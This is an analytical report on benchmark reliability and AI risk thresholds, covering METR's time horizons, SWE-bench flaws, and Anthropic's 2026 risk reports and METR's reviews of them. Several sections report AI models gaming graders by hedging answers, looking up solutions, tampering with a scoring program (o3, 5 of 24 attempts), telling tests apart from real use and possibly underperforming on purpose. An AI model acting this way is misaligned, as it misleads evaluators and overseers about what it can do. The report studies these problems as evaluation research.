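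| BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | Opus 5.5 | 83.5% | 47.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Grok 4.6 | 84.6% | 45.5% |

Lower scores on the new questions don't prove that models had studied the public ones, because the new questions may be harder. Mercor also has a commercial reason to show that public tests no longer work well. But Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are less than a point apart on the public version of BrowseComp and almost 25 points apart on the extended one. This large difference between the models didn't show up in the public scores, whether because of memorized answers or easy questions.

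### Satisfying the grader without doing the work

In July 2026, Mercor noticed that models were raising their APEX-Agents scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. It worked because the grader checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response. Suppose a task has four graded points with two plausible answers each. A model that guesses one answer for each point gets all four right one time in 16, while a model that lists both answers always passes. Its response would still not be acceptable work from a banker, who has to give the client a single valuation.

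Mercor removed the affected scores, rewrote tasks so that each had one clear answer, told models not to hedge, and built an AI judge that gives hedged answers no credit. Some older models' scores still fell by more than 20% under the new judge, despite the instruction not to hedge. The stricter judge also wrongly failed 8.0% of correct items, up from 5.3% with the previous judge.

GPT-5's gain on GDPval from better-formatted files suggests that presentation can sway human graders too. The Decoder points out that PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files made up more than 80% of the deliverables, and that Claude Opus 4.1 did far worse against human experts when the deliverable was plain text. It attributes this gap to graders rewarding neat layout even when the content is no better. That is plausible but unproven, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and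 involve different kinds of work, as Patwardhan and colleagues note.

Automated grading makes style easier to exploit, because a developer can run the grader thousands of times and keep whatever it rewards. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% at which experts agreed with one another. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors are random or always favor the same style, and only a consistent preference is worth training for. *The effort halo*, an analysis by the software vendor Faros AI, gives an example from programming, in which AI judges gave a model that solved 16% of the tasks a higher average mark than one that solved 33%.

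Tests that run code have a different weakness, since the model may be able to find the answer. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks it used allowed some form of cheating. The test files sometimes included the project's later history, which contained the official solution, and agents could also search the web for solutions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), from Scale AI, describes how a model that never saw the answers in training can still look them up online during the test.

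Code can also pass a test and still be unfit for use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real software issues and found an average success rate of 38% with automatic scoring. That overestimated the model's ability, even though the model had not cheated, because the scoring did not check whether the code was documented, came with adequate tests of its own and was easy to maintain.

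### The dispute over METR's suite

Purpose-built evaluations can have the same weaknesses as job tests, and often have fewer tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, makes this criticism of METR's time horizons. It argues that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, most of which were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering. A developer could commission similar tasks, train a model on them and sharply raise the model's measured horizon.

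The post also shows how a few tasks can shift an estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures pulled down the whole fitted curve.

By a rough estimate, a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by about half by getting it to succeed on five more of the 14 tasks. A commenter on the post gives overall scores of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about twice as long. The suite then had about 170 tasks. If each counted equally, the five-point difference would be eight or nine tasks, so each extra success would lengthen the horizon by roughly 9%. A gain of half would be large for so little training material, though still well within METR's error margins for a single model.

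METR's choice of curve probably does not explain the steady exponential trend, although the post's author also suspected that it did. A METR employee, speaking personally, tried a different curve and still got an exponential trend. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length, without assuming any particular curve, and got a similar trend with wider error margins. The post's author accepted that the curve probably mattered little, but still saw a problem in the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities.

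METR has largely conceded that point. Thomas Kwa, in a METR (2026) post on the limits of time horizons, writes that developers can train on anything a program can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard. Kwa still defends the long-run trend because horizons have grown so much that errors in individual tasks hardly affect the slope.

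That defense works for the trend, because many developers would have had to game the suite a little more with each generation to fake it. But it doesn't help an assessor decide whether one new model has crossed a threshold, because a few well-chosen exercises could shift a single model's result.

The dispute mostly overlooks that training a model to raise its score can also make it more dangerous. A developer that trained a model on cybersecurity contests to improve its METR score would probably make it better at hacking. The horizon would then exaggerate how well the model works alone in general, but the added danger would be real. Training on APEX-Agents tasks makes a model better at tax law, which is much less useful to an attacker.

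METR's results also depend on choices of analysis, and in March METR (2026) reported that they were becoming more sensitive to these choices as models approached the top of the suite. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR found and published this error itself, but an organization with a stake in the outcome would have had the same freedom to choose its analysis.

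### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, both overstated and understated models' abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slowdown.

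Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests would fail a correct repair because they required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others because they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, and all three could reproduce official solutions or exact details for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the problem and its fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a requirement that the problem didn't state but that it remembered from the software's release notes.

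About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are flawed. If a model could pass them only by knowing the hidden requirements, the highest honest score would be about 84%, barely above the record. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six months of progress. Scores this close to the maximum could measure what a model has memorized more than how well it programs.

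OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken. The best models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers put these tasks at 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put them at 4.1%.

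The company tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, so these errors mattered for safety assessment as well as marketing. A model can look safer than it is when tests reject its correct work, and more dangerous than it is when it has memorized the answers.

### Who gains from a high score

Developers usually want their models to score high on job-task benchmarks such as GDPval, because customers pay for useful work and a low score would make the model harder to sell. They may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, since crossing a capability threshold can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. This difference suggests that developers are less likely to understate a model's performance on job-task benchmarks.

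How hard a developer tries to get good results can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose a job test requires some of the dangerous ability. The developer tries hard, so models with the ability fail only 10% of the time, while models without it fail 40%. A failure then multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. Now suppose models without the ability fail a better, purpose-built test 90% of the time, but the developer makes little effort and models with the ability fail 35%. A failure then multiplies the odds by 0.35 / 0.90, or about 0.39. In this invented example, failing the cruder job test is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability.

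Occupational measures lose their advantage of being harder to game when the job doesn't require the dangerous ability. A model's best effort on a legal memo doesn't show what it knows about pathogens. Even for security work, a developer can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without lowering its occupational score, because filters can block hacking questions while leaving the underlying skill in place, and office customers wouldn't notice.

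A developer can also game these measures less visibly through its choice of settings. Patwardhan and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer improved their GDPval results. A developer could therefore use the maximum reasoning setting for the job benchmark and a lower one for the test of dangerous capabilities, and both scores would be genuine. A large gap between the scores is a reason to ask whether the developer used the same model, tools and budget for each.

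Commercial pressure does not apply to every model. A company that keeps a model for its own research doesn't need the model's scores to attract customers. A company that sells security tools may want a high hacking score, and one that expects strict regulation of powerful models may be less eager to publish high job scores. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognized a test and expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

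The incentive that makes it hard for developers to understate job scores also encourages them to inflate the scores. Job scores are therefore more useful for questioning a suspiciously low danger score than for showing that a model is dangerous, at least when the job and the dangerous task require the same skills.

### Defenses and what they miss

Held-out tasks, which the evaluator never publishes, are the usual protection against memorized answers. GDPval has 1,100 tasks outside its public subset, but OpenAI controls them and also competes on the benchmark. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the tasks for flaws. Auditors could find the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read every problem and test. An independent body that holds the tasks and lets a few outside experts inspect them would largely avoid both problems.

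Fresh tasks are safer still, since no model can have trained on them, but they take a lot of work to create and become outdated. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an April 2026 post, asked why METR didn't simply add more long tasks. METR staff replied that human timings for its existing tasks had taken several researcher-years. A suite of long programming tasks that they built with Epoch AI was partly out of date before it was finished, because models had begun to solve it during development.

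Outside graders have no stake in the developer's result, but neat formatting can impress them as easily as anyone else. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chatbot ranking that adjusts statistically for each response's length, formatting and loading time, so that these don't decide which model wins. This adjustment could go too far on job tasks, where a longer report is sometimes better because it covers more. Experts could instead verify the figures and open the underlying files, which is slower but more direct.

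For agents, the most informative check is to read the full record of what the model did. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, had AI reviewers read every run and people check each suspected exploit by hand. It counted a run as an exploit only if the commands showed an intent to game the test, such as editing the program that collects the scores. The model's stated reasoning could support a finding but wasn't required, because some models' reasoning is much more visible than others'. Attempts that the model later reversed also counted, which matters for judging danger because an assessor wants to know about any attempt.

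Poolside used a similar combination of AI and human review on its own runs. After removing the leaked solutions from the test files, it found no significant cheating. Developers' reviews of their own models are weaker evidence than outside reviews, but Poolside also sent its repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers, so later users benefit from them.

Reviewers who read the records are better at catching shortcuts than at catching memorized answers. GPT-5.2 happened to mention the release notes it remembered, but a model could write the same repair without mentioning its source. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the records so that more people can look for what the first reviewers missed.

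Some benchmark designers now look for exploitable flaws before scoring any model. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an automated system that searches a benchmark's design for ways to score without doing the work and fixes the flaws that allow them. It comes with a checklist for people building new tests. These tools protect against flaws in the grader, but they can't stop a developer from buying 2,000 similar tasks or choosing which results to publish.

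## How have developers used job-based evidence in decisions about risk?

AI companies have used comparisons with human workers to report test results and to define capability thresholds. To use a threshold that describes a job, they have had to decide which parts of the job count, who judges whether a model can do them, and whether replacing a worker is the right thing to watch for. These decisions are needed even when the threshold seems easy to check because the job is familiar to everyone at the company, such as that of a junior researcher.

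### Thresholds that describe a worker

Three leading developers wrote thresholds for AI research as comparisons with their own staff.

| Company and date of policy | What the model has to match | Must it replace anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | An entry-level researcher who works only remotely | Yes, one worker |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Any team of Google researchers working on improving AI, at about the same cost | Yes, a whole team |
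| OpenAI, April 2025 | The benefit of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | No |

OpenAI's comparison is about uplift, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without being able to finish a project alone. Google DeepMind's threshold is much more demanding. If "any team" means every team, a model that could replace nine out of ten teams would still not meet it.

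None of the three descriptions lists the tasks that make up the job, so a model that writes excellent code but can't choose experiments might pass or fail depending on who is judging. A task list like Epoch's could make the standard clearer. The standard can also rise as AI improves, because a junior researcher who uses AI gets more done than one who doesn't. OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing its researchers' productivity with a 2024 baseline.

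### Freelance coding as evidence of autonomy

OpenAI also used a job-task benchmark in its risk assessments. In February 2025, the company released SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork for which clients had paid freelancers a total of $1 million. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4.5, called a system card and published the same month, included SWE-Lancer among its tests of model autonomy.

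OpenAI (2025) classified GPT-4.5 as low risk for autonomy and medium risk overall, based only partly on the freelance jobs. It noted that GPT-4.5 did worse than several existing OpenAI models on most of the company's danger tests, so it added no capability that was not already available. METR had access to an earlier version for a week and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes, using software optimized for a different model.

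This is a reasonable way to use a job benchmark. A model that often fails at ordinary paid programming probably can't run a long technical operation by itself, provided the testers gave it good tools. OpenAI described its results as lower bounds because better tools or further training might bring out more ability. High scores on SWE-Lancer would have been much weaker evidence that a model could run such an operation, because the benchmark's jobs don't require a model to obtain money or computing power or to avoid being shut down.

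By April 2025, OpenAI had revised its framework to track AI self-improvement instead of autonomy. Fixing a client's web application is weaker evidence of self-improvement than of autonomy. OpenAI put its o3 and o4-mini models below the High threshold for self-improvement. In outside tests, METR measured a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3, but in one AI research task, o3 tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 attempts. METR counted successful cheating as failure, which kept the tampered scores from overstating o3's research ability.

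### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might automate research in AI or other sensitive fields. The company argued that a model unable to do an entry-level researcher's job could not automate all of Anthropic's research, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

By then, ordinary tests could no longer support the first step. Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, the test that OpenAI abandoned the same month. It scored at or near the maximum on most of one internal set of machine-learning tasks. On another set, based partly on projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, it scored 0.613. The designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, so this score did not rule it out.

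Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it did. Staff said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself, didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities, and was poor at revising plans when new information came in.

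These comments are informative because they describe parts of the job that the coding tests left out. The headline result is much weaker evidence, because even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/16)). The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, so some of them thought it made them several times as productive even though they didn't consider it a substitute for a junior colleague.

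The report handled biology differently. In an earlier trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times. The trial tested written plans rather than laboratory work and used an older model, but it had a control group. Because the survey lacked one, it recorded what people thought Claude could do for them rather than what it did.

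### What METR found wrong with the survey

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it relied heavily on outside evidence, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field in months of public use.

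METR objected most to the question's answer choices. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it. A 45% chance that AI could replace junior researchers within three months would not have justified calling the risk very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model required the next level of safeguards. The key question appeared in a table labeled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues compared with the answer choices.

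Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR criticized Anthropic for counting that person as a no. An accurate summary would have reported 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

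Following up with only those five is a problem even if nobody pressured them. If some of the other 11 had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, Anthropic would not have found out, so corrections could only lower the number of worrying answers. METR had no reason to think the conversations were coercive, though it saw only summaries of them.

METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that the drop-in test measures the wrong thing if the danger comes from the speed of research. A company could automate all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. No model would have replaced a researcher, but progress could become much faster, with most of the dangers that Anthropic had described.

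### Why reported speedups are unreliable

METR also doubted that staff could judge their own productivity, because programmers in its early-2025 experiment worked more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up (METR, 2025). Surveys could therefore exaggerate uplift.

By early 2026 the experiment had become unreliable in the opposite direction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that recent models do speed programmers up. But some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they didn't want to work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much they got done.

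If people withhold tasks that AI speeds up, a study will understate the speedup. In an invented example, a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest. All ten take 7.5 hours with AI, so work goes 1.33 times as fast. If the programmer withholds three of the five faster tasks, the remaining seven hours of work take six hours, and the study measures a speedup of only 1.17. As AI becomes more useful, people have more reason to withhold tasks, and such a study will understate its effect more.

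Anthropic's figures are also hard to compare over time because its surveys sampled different groups. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post about an earlier system card, cites a median self-reported uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users of the company's models. February's survey deliberately included more ordinary users and again had a median of 2. The unchanged median doesn't show that uplift had stopped rising, because the second group was probably less inclined to report large gains. Citing METR's experiment, wunan suspected that the earlier numbers were inflated.

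### What the International AI Safety Report concludes about tests

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. The report treats labor market disruption as a separate risk from malicious use and loss of control, so it uses economic evidence mainly as evidence about work.

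Two of its conclusions affect how well economic benchmarks can serve as evidence of danger. The first is that ability is "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well on some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones, including recovering from basic errors in long workflows. A good average on office tasks can therefore hide a weakness that would stop a long autonomous operation, or a strength in a field that the benchmark doesn't cover.

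The second conclusion is that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. Both problems can affect economic benchmarks too.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. They don't recommend particular policies. Anthropic faced a version of this dilemma in the second half of the year.

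### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in July 2026. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold can now be met in either of two ways. The first is still a job comparison, but a much broader one, requiring a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years used to.

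For the second route, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying chips. Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic can meet the threshold if it expects the doubling but has not yet observed it.

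This wording addresses METR's main objection to the February report, because research can now meet the threshold while people still direct it. It also makes the threshold harder to check from outside. Anyone can give a model a junior researcher's assignment and examine the result, but measuring the company's pace requires data that only the company has.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on biology. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the new threshold requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but don't meet the new threshold.

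The new biological threshold is based on whether a model can substitute for an expert, so it doesn't count help with one difficult step, which may be all that an attacker with some expertise needs. Anthropic had just reduced the same weakness in its threshold for AI research. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company replaced simple definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to apply, but in this case it also made the threshold harder to meet.

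### The August report and METR's review

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered February to July. It rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the judgment noticeably less confident than before. The company's clearest task-based tests had become saturated, so they no longer registered improvements. Anthropic relied instead on signs of acceleration, which it estimated at "less than a factor of 2".

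METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated that its private figures implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally true, but a reader could not have guessed how close the number was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

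METR's own testing now plays a smaller part in such judgments. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days with the model and ran only a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. An evaluator who depends on the developer's data can see much more than an outsider, but can't easily detect a mistake in how the developer collected it.

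### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most thorough study of the question ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

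METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
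| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

We can't tell from the data whether the pace has doubled, since 2 lies well inside the confidence interval. The 1.4 figure is the strongest reason for doubt. METR says it could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, they account for part of the apparent acceleration.

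The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that a recent Anthropic system card had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and that the figure rose to about 1.9 when newer internal models were included. Someone who tested only public products would have seen a smaller acceleration, and would have seen it later.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. If the 80% is even roughly right, the acceleration easily meets Anthropic's requirement that automation play a substantial part, and only the pace remains in doubt.

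Outsiders can check little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It also says much of that material was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

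### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace implies about individual researchers. Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows as before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. Let a be the share of progress that they used to supply. To double the total, they must improve

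1 + 1/a

times as fast. That is 3 times if they supplied half of past progress and 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and its causes.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, researchers' labor has to increase by the square of the speedup, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

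The match is weaker support than it looks. Under Greenblatt's rough rule, progress grows with labor raised to the power 0.55, so a 3.5-fold uplift (2 to the power 1/0.55) is enough to double the pace. A 12-fold uplift would make progress almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate. Either the staff overestimate their speed, as METR's programmers did, or the rule omits too much of the difficulty that Cotra describes.

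### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic announced in a filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared successive versions of the filing with the company's other documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | First filing | It might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward |
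| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed such an acceleration before |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". That rate of progress met the threshold. The job-based criterion was not close to being met, since Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

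Companies have good reason to rely on expectations, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that caused it. A company that waits for the trend to become clear will act late. However, nobody outside the company can test its judgment. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, and it didn't specify in the filing which models it means, how fast it expects progress to become, or when.

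Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training models. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behavior by people or models, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. In the November filing, the company said it was still evaluating what the determination meant.

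### What job-based measures would have shown by then

Someone who followed only job-based evidence would have had several results to consult by November 2026.

| Measure | Result | What it suggested about the pace of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 exposure scores | Unchanged since 2023 | Nothing |
| Anthropic's entry-level research tasks | Score just past the rule-out line in February | The old job threshold might be close |
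| Anthropic's staff survey | No clear yes in February, after follow-up | No replacement for a junior researcher yet |
| GDPval | Parity with experts by early 2026 | Models were useful for office work |
| Remote Labor Index | Best automation rate 15.8% in July | Most whole projects still needed people |
| Epoch's tasks from its own staff | No output met the standard for employees | Research still needed people |

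These results would have been mixed evidence. The easier tests could no longer measure progress, while models still failed at whole jobs in the harder ones. Neither group of tests measured how fast people worked with the models. Under the bottleneck formula, research can go twice as fast while people still do an essential part of it, so the failures were no evidence against a doubling of research speed.

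Records of how Anthropic's staff used AI were a better warning sign. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. That figure shows only how widely staff used Claude, but Kwa derived an uplift of about 2.5 from the eightfold rise in code output. Under Greenblatt's rule, that uplift implies progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is within the confidence interval that METR later published.

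That agreement may be partly luck. The lower estimate of 1.6, which discounts the extra code more heavily, would imply a pace only 1.3 times the old one. The calculation used the combined output of people and AI, and a guess at how much of the job had been coding. An occupational database could at best have helped with that guess. The code count came from inside Anthropic, and outsiders had it only because the company chose to publish it.
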